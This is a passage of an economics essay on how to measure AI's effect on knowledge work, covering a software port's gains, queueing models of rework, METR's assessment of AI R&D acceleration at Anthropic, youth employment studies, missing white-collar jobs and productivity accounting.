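The third value is what users gained. The new version fixes 128 bugs, runs 2% to 5% faster and takes up about 20% less disk space on Linux and Windows. Memory use in a test that repeats the same build 2,000 times fell from 6.7 gigabytes to 0.6. The port also introduced 19 known faults, which the team has since fixed. Claude Code, which runs on Bun, now starts in 464 milliseconds instead of 517, and Sumner writes that otherwise "barely anyone noticed".

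These gains are hard to price because Bun is free. If people start such programs 10 million times a day, saving 53 milliseconds each time adds up to 147 hours a day, but each saving is too short for anyone to use. Fewer crashes are probably worth more, and so is a language that catches many memory errors before a program runs. The gains could be worth well over or well under $900,000 to users.

Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a model that the company had not yet released. He had a reason to present the port favorably, but outsiders can check much of his account because the code is public. The port is also unusually easy to judge because Bun has an extensive test suite, and a law firm has nothing similar for its contracts. The suite makes over a million checks and is written in a third language, so Sumner could run it unchanged on the new version.

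### Rework and queues

Fixing the 19 faults in Bun is an example of rework, the labour of finding and correcting errors in finished work. An activity count usually records the first draft but either misses the correction or counts it as additional output.

Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use the mathematics of queues to show how a tool that saves time on the average task can still slow down a workflow. In their model, tasks arrive at random and wait for a team that handles them one at a time. AI writes a first draft at almost no cost, and a person reviews it. Some errors get past the reviewer and come back as rework for the same team. For a team that can do one hour of work per hour, the average wait before somebody starts on a task is:

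Average wait = (tasks per hour × average of the squared task times) ÷ (2 × (1 − tasks per hour × average task time))

The squares matter because one very long task holds up everything behind it.

Suppose one contract arrives every two hours on average and a lawyer takes exactly an hour to review each. The average wait before review is (0.5 × 1) ÷ (2 × 0.5) = 0.5 hours, so a client gets the contract back after an hour and a half on average. With AI, the lawyer needs half an hour to check a draft, but one draft in ten contains an error that the lawyer misses, and correcting it takes another 4 hours.

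The average task now takes 54 minutes instead of 60, but the average of the squared times rises from 1 to 0.9 × 0.5² + 0.1 × 4.5² = 2.25. The average wait becomes (0.5 × 2.25) ÷ (2 × 0.55) = 1.02 hours, and a client gets the contract back after about an hour and 55 minutes. The lawyer spends 10% less time on each contract on average, but clients wait 28% longer to get it back. A count of first drafts per hour of the lawyer's time would double.

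The effect depends on how busy the team is. If more than about 0.93 contracts arrived per hour, the team would be close to overload without AI, and the small saving in average time would shorten the queue. Bartolucci and Vivo's own example has a similar turning point at about 0.76 tasks an hour, assuming that tasks take an hour on average by hand and 0.85 hours with AI, and that 15% of errors escape. At half a task an hour, AI lengthens the wait from 33 minutes to 42 but shortens the work by 9 minutes, so customers get their results at almost the same time. Their paper shows that AI can slow down a workflow, but firms would have to measure their own rework to find out whether it slows theirs.

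If a team receives 1.1 tasks an hour and each takes an hour by hand, its backlog grows without limit. If tasks done with AI take 0.85 hours on average, including rework, the team can keep up by sending at least 61% of its tasks through AI.

In the model, busy reviewers also check less because each minute spent on one draft delays all the tasks behind it. A rational reviewer with a long queue therefore checks only the riskiest drafts. In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's simulations, as risky drafts become more common and the queue grows, the reviewer's threshold for checking a draft rises from an 11% to a 33% chance of error.

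Bartolucci and Vivo assume that the errors return to the team that made them, but in an office they often reach someone else. Kate Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025), writing in *Harvard Business Review*, coined the word "workslop" for AI-generated work that looks finished but leaves the recipient to correct or complete it. Of the 1,150 US office workers they surveyed, 40% had received some in the previous month, and respondents estimated that dealing with each case took almost two hours.

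Those figures are recipients' own estimates, and people judge time badly. The survey also doesn't compare this work with the careless work that colleagues sent one another before AI. It doesn't measure the net effect either. If a sender saves three hours and a colleague loses two, the firm still gains an hour. But the sender's activity count rises by one document, while no count includes the colleague's lost time.

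### The AI laboratories

AI replacing knowledge work should be easiest to see at AI developers, because their staff use the best models and their systems record nearly everything. These firms also publish activity counts. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did before 2025. Claude now writes more than 80% of the code Anthropic merges, according to Fortune (2026).

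Given these two figures, people could be writing either more or less code than before, so they do not show that AI has replaced 80% of human programming. Suppose an engineer used to ship 10,000 lines a quarter and now ships 80,000. If AI writes exactly 80% of the new total, the engineer writes 16,000 lines, 60% more than before. If AI writes 90%, the engineer writes 8,000, which is 20% less. The share of code written by AI is therefore a poor measure of how much human coding has disappeared unless the total stays the same.

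Anthropic also estimates that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, according to *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026). That is about a third of Claude's share of the company's code.

METR, an outside group, has tried to measure results instead of activity. From August to October 2026, its staff worked at Anthropic and examined whether the company's models were improving faster, and whether AI was the reason. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

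*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of evidence, which includes data on each stage of training, computing power, scores for unreleased models, forecasts and interviews. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds staffing data and employee surveys. METR did not try the unreleased models itself and took no payment from Anthropic.

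The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on the index have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. The index also has the usual weaknesses of benchmarks, and Anthropic's models are close to the top of some of the tests.

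METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. On a simple reading, progress without AI would have been about 1.2 times its old rate. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but the public cannot check the rest of its reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and it redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. It said the details could help other developers. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities.

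METR could at least disclose where it disagreed with Anthropic. In August, Anthropic reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa (*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026) reports that METR calculated a 1.97-fold speedup from one indicator in the private version of that report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judges it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

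For AI progress to double in pace, researchers' labour has to speed up by much more than two times, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. (She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.) Models improve through better methods and more training compute. Compute growth has not sped up, so methods must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Finding better methods takes both researchers and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, researchers' labour has to speed up by the square of the speed-up in methods, or roughly four to nine times. Because ideas get harder to find, Cotra puts the current figure at about ten. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

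Estimates from the amount of code are much lower. Kwa treats research as a mixture of coding and other work, such as planning experiments:

Researcher speed-up = (growth in code per person)^(share of time spent coding before AI)

If researchers produce eight times as much code and used to spend half their time coding, the speed-up is 8^0.5 = 2.8. If half the new code is padding, the speed-up is 4^0.5 = 2. If researchers used to spend only a quarter of their time coding, the speed-up is 8^0.25 = 1.7. Third Bit cites a field study in which 20 developers spent about a quarter of their day coding, though they were not AI researchers.

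Kwa's figures leave out AI's help with work other than coding, so part of the gap between 2.8 and 10 may be real. They also describe the spring of 2026, while Cotra's describe the autumn. Cotra's estimate depends on METR's doubling, on AI having caused it and on her assumption about how much computing power matters. The staff's estimate is the weakest of the three. In a May review of an earlier risk report, METR (2026) gave little weight to Anthropic's staff survey because of its small sample, its framing and people's poor record at estimating such effects.

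### Counts that hold up against outcomes

Kwa also defends code counts, arguing that researchers choose how to spend their time and would not produce eight times as much code if it were useless to them. If AI made coding faster but the extra code did little for research, they would soon turn to other work, and the amount of code would rise less. In his model, the estimated speed-up therefore stays close to 2.8 whether code and other research work substitute for each other easily or hardly at all. The argument fails to the extent that people write code with AI because they enjoy it or because their employer counts it. Kwa accepts that some may do it for enjoyment, and some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his conclusion.

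Some activity measures correlate with outcomes. Third Bit cites a research programme, DORA, which found four measures of software teams that correlate with better performance across the whole organisation: how often a team releases changes, how long a change takes to reach users, how many releases cause failures and how quickly the team repairs them. The last two would capture much of the rework that a count of lines of code misses. However, DORA found these correlations before coding agents existed, and a team can score well on all four measures while building the wrong product.

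The GitHub data on developers who adopted AI tools allow a similar check, because they cover both activity and published releases. If the relationships in those data were steady, twice as many commits would correspond to about 19% more releases, and twice as many lines to about 7% more. A firm could use such a rate to convert its daily activity counts into an estimate of something closer to output. It would have to recalculate the rate with every new generation of tools, because AI inflates lines much more than releases.

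At Anthropic, code per person and benchmark progress both accelerated, so the code count correctly showed the direction of change. But code per person rose eightfold, while benchmark progress less than doubled.

In customer support, firms can check tickets against repeat contacts, which did not fall in Alibaba's trial.

Law firms could check their counts by redoing a sample of the work by hand, but this could use up much of the time that AI saved. Suppose a legal team wants to know whether its 4-hour reviews with AI miss problems that the old 10-hour reviews caught. Repeating ten of the year's 100 reviews by hand would take 100 hours, a sixth of the 600 that AI saved. If 5% of the new reviews contain a serious error, there is a 60% chance that the sample includes none of them. Repeating 50 reviews would reduce that chance to less than 8%, but it would take 500 of the 600 hours saved.

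## What jobs, hiring and pay reveal

Employers record headcount, hours and pay because they need the figures for wages and taxes. Counting the lawyers on a payroll requires no judgement about what a contract review is worth. If AI replaces paid work, employers should eventually pay for fewer hours of labour, and their records should show it. But employers also cut hours when interest rates rise, customers leave or work moves abroad, so a fall in hours alone does not show that AI caused it.

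### How productivity changes hours

Hours worked equal output divided by output per hour. Suppose AI raises output per hour by g percent and competition pushes prices down by about the same percentage. The elasticity of demand, e, is the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%, so customers buy about e × g percent more. Subtracting the growth in output per hour gives the change in hours:

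Change in hours ≈ e × g − g = (e − 1) × g

If g is 10% and e is 0.5, customers buy 5% more and hours fall by about 5%. If e is 1.5, customers buy 15% more and hours rise by about 5%. This approximation is poor for large changes. The exact rule is to multiply hours by the growth factor of output per hour raised to the power e − 1. For the legal team that raised its output per hour 2.5-fold, hours fall by 28% if e is 0.64 and rise by 20% if e is 1.2.

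Employment can rise in an occupation where AI does many of the tasks and fall in one where it does few. Suppose AI takes over half the hours that go into a typical program, the price halves, and the price elasticity of demand for software is 1.5. Customers then buy 2.8 times as many programs, and programmers work 41% more hours in total. Now suppose AI takes over only a tenth of the hours in a company audit, and the price falls by a tenth. The law requires audits, so a lower price hardly raises demand, and the elasticity might be 0.2. Auditors' total hours then fall by 8%.

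Accounting software may have had the effect in the first example. National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) recalls that the researchers Carl Frey and Michael Osborne put the probability of computerisation at 97% or more for accounting, bookkeeping, payroll and tax preparation. US employment in these services doubled between 1990 and 2024, from 0.6 million to 1.2 million, more than twice the growth rate of all non-farm jobs. Either cheaper bookkeeping brought in many new customers, or demand grew for other reasons, such as a growing number of businesses. The formula needs another term for those reasons, d:

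Change in hours ≈ (e − 1) × g + d

A 5% fall in hours could mean that AI raised productivity by 10% and e is 0.5, but it could equally mean that AI did nothing and clients cut their budgets by 5%. If firms keep the savings instead of lowering prices, e has no effect and hours fall by roughly g. Because the change in hours is a single number that depends on three unknowns (g, e and d), researchers look for groups of workers who have the same d but differ in how much AI affects them.

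### Young workers in exposed occupations

The most closely watched comparison uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms with more than 26 million US workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed a fixed set of these firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. They matched job titles to occupations and sorted the occupations into five groups by β exposure score.

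Total employment at these firms rose by about 6% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. It rose by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations, so there was no general loss of jobs. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three fifths (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

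The 19% shortfall applies to a small group. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, and 57% of them were in the two most exposed fifths in November 2022. The shortfall therefore equals at most about 1.2% of the jobs at these firms.

The gap came from hiring. Since 2022 people have become less likely to leave their jobs, and the rate of leaving fell at least as much for young workers in the most exposed occupations as for those in the least exposed. That rate should have risen if firms had been replacing their young staff with AI. However, one study that Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite finds signs of higher layoffs among exposed college graduates in California.

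Employment of young workers fell mainly in occupations where people use Claude for automation, and was flat or rising where they mostly use it for augmentation. This is weaker evidence of substitution than it appears, because Anthropic's labels for automation and augmentation describe the form of a conversation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces knowledge people learn from textbooks and complements knowledge they gain through practice. That would explain why experience protected workers, but the link between textbook knowledge and slow hiring disappears once the researchers account for how many graduates an occupation employs.

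### Other explanations for the gap

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several rival explanations by adjusting for other characteristics of each occupation. For firms with data since 2018, the table shows how much lower employment growth was for workers aged 22 to 25 in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed fifth.

| Adjusted for | Shortfall, percentage points |
|---|---|
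| Nothing | 17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 |
| Remote work | 15.2 |
| Share of college graduates | 9.1 |
| All three | 8.0 |

Interest rates are a plausible cause because they began to rise in March 2022. According to Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning*, Iscenko and Curto Millet found that job advertisements in exposed occupations started to decline more than those in other occupations that year, before ChatGPT was released. Adjusting for interest rates hardly changes the shortfall, but the adjustment is based on how occupations responded to rate changes before 2020, mostly in industries that produce goods, so it may miss the effect on offices. A better argument against interest rates is that the gap kept widening after rates had stabilised and then fallen.

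Technology firms hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back afterwards, but leaving out those firms, or all computer occupations, barely changes the result. Young people's employment in the occupations most exposed to AI rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed between 2018–19 and mid-2020. That gain had disappeared by November 2022. If firms had only been correcting a boom, the decline should have stopped there, but it continued for about another 17 points.

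Education is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. Adjusting for it halves the shortfall, and with all three adjustments the remaining 8 points could be due to chance. Graduates make up no more than 35% of workers in any of the least exposed fifth of occupations, so the data can barely separate the effect of AI from a bad market for graduates. Adjusting for education may also remove part of AI's effect, if AI is best at what colleges teach. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the two estimates as the ends of a range and do not claim to have measured a causal effect.

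The size of the gap also depends on the sample. Between 2022 and 2024 it was 13 points at ADP's clients, but in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, it was 2 points and may have been zero. In professional, information and financial services, the two sources gave similar gaps of 23 and 21 points. They differed most in education, health and public administration. The evidence of fewer openings for young people is therefore much stronger for office industries than for the whole economy.

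### Workplaces that adopted chatbots

Comparing occupations does not show whether the firms that stopped hiring were the ones using AI, but Danish records make it possible to check. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) links a late-2024 survey of 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces to official records of monthly pay and hours up to December 2024. The survey covered 11 occupations exposed to AI, including accountants, lawyers, software developers and teachers.

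Humlum and Vestergaard compared how pay had changed since November 2022 for chatbot users and similar non-users. The difference was close to zero, and they could rule out an average effect on pay or hours larger than 2%. The same held for people who used chatbots every day and for those who said they saved more than an hour a day. Users did earn more than non-users, by about 9% if their employer encouraged the tools and 4% if not, but they had already earned more before ChatGPT existed.

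Denmark also lost early-career jobs in exposed occupations, but workplaces that encouraged chatbots lost no more than the others. The largest effect that fits the data would lower the share of young workers at those workplaces by a third of a percentage point. About 43% of workplaces encouraged chatbots, so adoption at those workplaces could explain at most 0.14 points of a national decline of about 0.6 points.

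This result is evidence against the idea that firms had replaced many juniors with chatbots by the end of 2024. Danish firms can hire and fire about as cheaply as American ones, so labour law does not explain the lack of change. However, firms may have hired fewer juniors because they expected AI to improve, whether or not they were using it yet, and comparing adopters with non-adopters would miss that. The records also end before AI agents became common, and the American gap has widened since.

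Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed executives in the United States, the UK, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI*. According to Humlum and Vestergaard, the survey found widespread adoption of generative AI, but executives too saw limited effects on employment. The executives' answers may miss jobs that firms never advertised, because a manager who leaves a post empty may not think of AI as the reason.

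Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) call AI's labour market effects so far "small and somewhat mixed" in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff review mostly completed in June. They see some effect on early-career workers and a few narrow occupations, and think most of the transition is still to come. They note that most US firms use AI lightly or not at all.

### What pay adds

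Pay might show AI's effect before employment does, but economic theory does not predict which way pay will move. It may rise if AI takes over a job's simple tasks, because the remaining work requires more expertise and fewer people can do it, but may fall if AI takes over the expert tasks, because more people can then do the job. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who draw this argument from the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson, found little difference in base pay between occupations exposed to AI and other occupations. The opposing effects may cancel out, or employers may be slow to change salaries. The payroll data also leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in highly paid exposed jobs.

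Average pay can rise without anyone getting a raise. Suppose a firm employs five juniors at $60,000 and five seniors at $120,000, for an average of $90,000. If three juniors leave and the firm replaces none of them, the average rises 14%, to about $103,000. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore also looked separately at people who stayed in their jobs and at new hires. Base pay grew slightly more slowly for people who stayed in jobs exposed to AI, whatever their age, but the differences were small compared with the gap in employment.

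In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper from the investment firm Apollo, Edlich and Slok (2026) compared 321 occupations between 2015 and 2025. They found that real wage growth after 2023 was 6.7% lower in occupations with heavy Claude use, with no detectable effect on employment. Service workers and the lowest-paid quarter accounted for most of the effect, and top earners showed no significant change, so even if the result is right, it is weak evidence about knowledge work. It also relies on matching Claude conversations to occupations, which classifiers often do badly.

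In Denmark, chatbot users were more likely than non-users to have switched occupations since 2022, often into IT support or office work. Earnings of the users who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers' earnings. People often switch occupations for better pay whether or not they use a chatbot, so a fairer comparison would be with non-users who also switched.

### The missing white-collar jobs

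Researchers can also estimate AI's possible effect by comparing employment with a projection of past growth. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by a former US commerce secretary, reported that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than expected. According to *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), the researchers extended the growth path of 2005 to 2019, which gives about 33.4 million jobs today, and subtracted the actual 31.9 million. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

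The size of the gap depends heavily on the projection. In the earlier *Three Million Missing Jobs*, the Institute's chief economist, Levanon, estimated a gap twice as large. He extended the trend from 2015 to 2019, when employment in finance, insurance, information, and professional and business services grew by 1.9% a year. The lower estimate uses a longer period that includes the recession of 2008 and 2009, which probably makes its projection flatter. The two estimates also appear to cover different jobs, since Levanon's figures imply actual employment of about 34.5 million.

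If Levanon had assumed growth of 1.5% a year, his gap would have been about 2.1 million instead of 3 million. At 1% a year, it would have been about 1 million. Nobody can observe how fast these industries would have grown without AI.

Levanon argues that firms were not just correcting excessive hiring, because white-collar employment had only reached its old trend by late 2022. Levanon also points out that information, the sector closest to technology, accounts for less than a tenth of the gap between employment and its trend, while professional and business services account for about two-thirds. But the first argument depends on the trend chosen. If the trend is growth of 1.5% a year, employment in late 2022 was about 400,000 above it, and some of the later decline would be a correction.

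The timing doesn't fit AI well either, because these industries began to lose jobs in late 2022, when ChatGPT had only just appeared. The Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026) attributed the decline to streamlining, corrections of over-hiring, and automation, including AI. The November report also mentions interest rates. AI could better explain why the gap kept growing than why it opened.

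Offshoring could produce the same pattern. A firm that moves its payroll department to Poland keeps its customers and revenue while its American headcount falls. The ADP data provide a partial test, because jobs that can be done remotely are easier to move abroad. Young people's employment grew more slowly in exposed occupations even where remote work is impractical, as for bank tellers and receptionists. Offshoring therefore cannot explain the whole gap among young workers, although it could account for part of the 1.5 million.

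AI can also lead to job cuts even when it does none of the work. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford University, notes that some firms seem to have cut staff to free up cash for AI investments. An estimate of missing jobs would include those cuts.

### People who were never hired

Layoff figures and unemployment claims count people who had a job, so they leave out graduates whom firms would have hired without AI. Suppose a firm employs 100 analysts, 15% of its analysts leave each year, and it hires only ten replacements a year. After three years it has 87 analysts and has laid off nobody. If the graduates it did not hire take jobs in cafés, they count as employed, so the unemployment rate does not change either.

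A fall in hiring can also overstate how many people AI has replaced, because firms hire less when fewer people leave. If only eight of the 100 analysts leave in a year, the firm needs eight replacements instead of 15, so its hiring falls by almost half although AI has replaced nobody. Since 2022 both hiring and departures have fallen across the US economy, which hurts newcomers most. Brynjolfsson and colleagues doubt that this explains their result, partly because they found a similar gap in occupations that employ few graduates, where young people's entry into exposed jobs is more like their entry into other jobs.

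Job advertisements show openings directly, but they are a poor substitute for data on hires. AI makes them easier to write, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite evidence that it leads employers to post jobs they are less likely to fill. Irwin and Brown report that in industries with widespread AI use, the share of advertisements for entry-level jobs was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026. That share hardly changed in the broader economy.

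### New tasks under old titles

Official records list a person's occupation, hours and pay, but not how they spent those hours. Suppose a paralegal spends 20 hours a week drafting documents and 20 hours on other work. With AI, drafting takes 5 hours, and she spends 10 of the hours saved checking the drafts and the other 5 interviewing witnesses. AI has replaced 15 hours of her drafting, but the records still show one paralegal working 40 hours at the same salary.

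The Danish survey suggests that this happens often. Among chatbot users, 85% said they spent the time they saved on other tasks, and fewer than 10% took more breaks. About 8% had taken on entirely new tasks because of AI where the employer did nothing to promote it, and about 17% where it did. Some 42% of the new AI-related tasks involved producing content with AI, 35% involved checking its output or compliance with rules, and 26% involved fitting AI into the workplace. (Humlum and Vestergaard's figures add up to slightly more than 100%.)

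AI also creates work for people who don't use it. One in ten teachers who had never used a chatbot reported extra work because of AI, mostly from monitoring and responding to their students' use of it. A teacher who spends three hours a week looking for AI-written homework either has three fewer hours for lessons or preparation or works unpaid in the evening, and her contracted hours stay the same. Employment can therefore stay stable when AI creates new work, as well as when it takes over existing work.

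Changes in job titles can also mislead. If a bank renames 50 of its 200 programmers "AI engineers" and they do much the same work, a study of programmers will show that a quarter of the jobs have gone. Exposure studies that score each occupation only once have a related problem, because the tasks in an occupation keep changing.

### Work that leaves the payroll

Griliches pointed out that petrol stations looked more productive when customers began to fill their own tanks. AI makes it easier for clients to do professional work themselves. Suppose a company used to pay a law firm for 600 hours a year to draft supply contracts, and its purchasing staff now draft them with a chatbot in 150 hours. The law firm records a loss of 600 hours, but AI has saved only 450. The other 150 are now worked by purchasing staff, whose job titles have nothing to do with law.

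Payroll data that leave out contractors can overstate or understate how much work AI has replaced. Brynjolfsson and colleagues' main sample contains only full-time employees of firms that stayed with ADP throughout, and few of these firms are very small. If a company replaces ten junior analysts with AI and five freelancers, the data show ten lost jobs, although people still do half of the work. If the company had always used ten freelancers and replaces five of them with AI, the data show no change. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also warn that jobs may have moved to firms outside their sample, such as the many new businesses that Americans have founded since the pandemic.

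## What national productivity figures can show

In 1987 the American economist Robert Solow remarked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The question now is whether the same is true of AI. National figures cannot show which tasks AI has taken over, but unlike payrolls, usage records and experiments, they leave out gains that one firm or worker makes at another's expense. If one law firm wins clients from another, or an office worker saves an hour by leaving a colleague an hour of corrections, national output per hour does not change.

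### Solow's paradox

Economists took about 13 years to agree on what computers had contributed (Highfill and Samuels, 2026, *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*). By the early 2000s, most accepted that producing information technology had been the main source of US TFP growth since the mid-1990s. Producing the technology and investing in it accounted for over a quarter of economic growth. Economists found little evidence that computers also raised TFP in the firms that used them.

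The statistics had also changed. In 1996 BEA adopted indexes that allow for buyers switching to products that become cheaper, such as computers. In 1999 it began to count software as investment, so a bank's purchase of a $1 million program, previously recorded as a business cost that added nothing to GDP, now added $1 million. Solow's puzzle was therefore resolved partly by a real acceleration in productivity and partly by better accounting. The gains were clearest in the industries that made the technology.

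### Growth accounting

Solow had helped to found growth accounting in the 1950s. The method divides growth in output per hour into three parts:

Labour productivity growth = TFP growth + (capital's share × growth in capital per hour) + (labour's share × growth in labour quality)

Labour quality is an estimate of workers' skill, based mainly on their age and education. Suppose capital's share is 0.4 and labour's is 0.6. If capital per hour grows by 2%, labour quality by 0.5% and TFP by 1%, labour productivity grows by 0.8 + 0.3 + 1 = 2.1%.

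AI can affect all three parts of labour productivity growth. If new data centres make capital per hour grow by 4% instead of 2%, labour productivity growth rises to 2.9%, even though TFP growth is unchanged. If firms stop hiring juniors, the average worker becomes older and better paid, so measured labour quality rises even if no one has learned anything new. TFP is the remainder, so it also includes any measurement errors.

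How firms pay for AI affects where its contribution appears in productivity figures. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) found in a survey of US executives that AI adoption was widespread but shallow. Most adopters rent their AI from outside providers, according to a summary published by RIETI, a Japanese research institute. Suppose a law firm pays $30,000 a year for an AI subscription and uses it to earn an extra $100,000 with the same staff. The subscription counts as a purchase from another company, so the firm's value added (its revenue minus such purchases) rises by only $70,000. The other $30,000 appears in the software industry's figures.

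If the firm had bought the software outright, the software would count as capital and the firm's value added would rise by $100,000. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026), in *Is Software Eating the World?*, argue that cloud subscriptions therefore hide some of the capital that other industries use and increase the measured profits of software producers.

### The productivity J-curve

Economists call a technology general-purpose if it spreads widely, keeps improving and leads to further inventions. Carollo and colleagues, following Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), think AI meets all three conditions. Firms usually have to train staff, redesign procedures and change who does what before they benefit from such a technology. This work is an investment because it pays off later, but the accounts seldom record it as one.

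Chad Syverson, an economist at the University of Chicago, describes what economists call the productivity J-curve in *Understanding AI and Productivity* (2026), a paper for the Economic Innovation Group, a US research organisation. While firms are investing, the national accounts count the hours spent developing procedures but not the procedures themselves, so measured productivity is too low. Later, firms use the procedures to produce more, but the accounts do not count them as an input, so measured productivity is too high.

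Suppose a consulting firm with 100 staff sells $10 million of advice a year. For two years, ten of the staff stop serving clients and redesign the firm's work around AI. They then return to their clients, and the new procedures raise sales to $11 million.

| | Sales | Unrecorded investment | True output | Measured TFP | True TFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $10m | $0 | $10m | 100 | 100 |
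| Years 1 and 2 | $9m | $1m | $10m | 90 | 100 |
| From year 3 | $11m | $0 | $11m | 110 | 100 |

True TFP does not change in this example, because the extra $1 million a year is the return on the earlier investment. Measured TFP falls by 10% and then settles 10% above its starting level. Measured output per hour rises by 22% in year 3, from $9 million to $11 million for the same hours, but the true rise is 10%. After that, measured output per hour is correct, but measured TFP remains too high for as long as the firm uses the procedures.

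The same logic gives an approximate rule for national growth:

Measured growth = true growth − rise in unrecorded investment as a share of output

If unrecorded investment rises from 1% to 2% of output in a year, measured growth that year is about one percentage point too low. If it stays at 2%, measured output is still too low, but its growth rate is correct. The J-curve can therefore explain years of slow growth only if firms keep putting a larger share of their effort into reorganising.

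Syverson, Erik Brynjolfsson and Daniel Rock found that, for earlier technologies, national figures could understate productivity for well over a decade, and the total error could reach 10% or more. Syverson thinks it is too early to say where AI is on the curve. If adoption is as shallow as Baslandze and colleagues found, most firms have not yet reorganised much, and the initial dip may still be small.

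### US productivity since 2022

US output per hour grew by about 1.5% a year in the 2010s and by about 2.2% a year from mid-2022, according to Syverson. If the faster rate lasted a decade, GDP per person would be about 7% higher than at the slower rate. The faster rate is still below the nearly 3% a year between 1995 and 2004. Syverson leaves out the jump and fall in productivity during the pandemic, which he thinks mostly reflected changes in which businesses were open and how fully they used their capacity.

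AI probably did not start the acceleration, because AI investment was still small in 2022. Syverson points to a change whose timing fits better, the rise in new businesses and in movement between jobs during the pandemic. Carollo and colleagues, the Federal Reserve staff economists, also think the pickup mostly reflects factors that predate generative AI, and that AI's effect on productivity has been small so far. Bontadini and colleagues attribute about half of US labour productivity growth, and half of its acceleration since 2017, to the production and use of software. Some of the current growth could be the later phase of a J-curve from software that firms installed before ChatGPT.

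In the third quarter of 2026, the latest with official figures, output per hour outside farming rose at an annual rate of 3.6%, or about 0.9% over the three months, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). In manufacturing the annual rate was only 0.3%. Productivity outside farming was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That is close to its average annual growth since 2022.

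A single quarter is weak evidence. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) reports that annualized GDP growth ranged from 0.2% in late 2025 to 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026. The 4.3% is an upward revision from late November, made after the productivity release, so the 3.6% productivity figure may change too.

If AI were already raising productivity, growth should have increased most in the sectors that use it most. Syverson compared the change in each sector's contribution to national productivity growth between 2007–2019 and 2019–2025 with the employment-weighted share of its firms that used AI in 2025. Contributions tended to rise more in sectors with more AI use, but the correlation was weak enough to be chance. Much of the weakness comes from retail, where productivity accelerated sharply although few firms use AI. Without retail, the correlation is more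 than twice as strong and less likely to be chance, but Syverson warns against dropping an observation because it does not fit.

The comparison is also limited because about half of the later period came before ChatGPT. Syverson weights sectors by hours worked, so a sector that produces a lot with few people has little influence on the result.

The information sector, which includes publishing, broadcasting, telecommunications and data centres, is the clearest case. FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector?* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, reports that the sector's output per worker rose by 13.70% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, compared with 2.17% for the whole economy. The sector employs 1.8% of US workers, but in early 2024 each produced about $585,000 a year, four times the national average. The sector therefore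 makes up roughly 7% of output at constant prices, and its growth could account for up to one percentage point of the national 2.17%.

However, output per worker in the information sector had already grown by an average of 7.68% a year since 2010. At that rate the sector would have contributed about half a point, so less than half a point of its contribution is unusual. Some of that probably comes from added capital, since a data centre that installs more servers produces more with the same few staff. Some comes from selling AI to other industries. The figures are therefore better evidence of a boom in producing AI than of publishers and broadcasters replacing their staff with it.

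### BEA's comparison of industries

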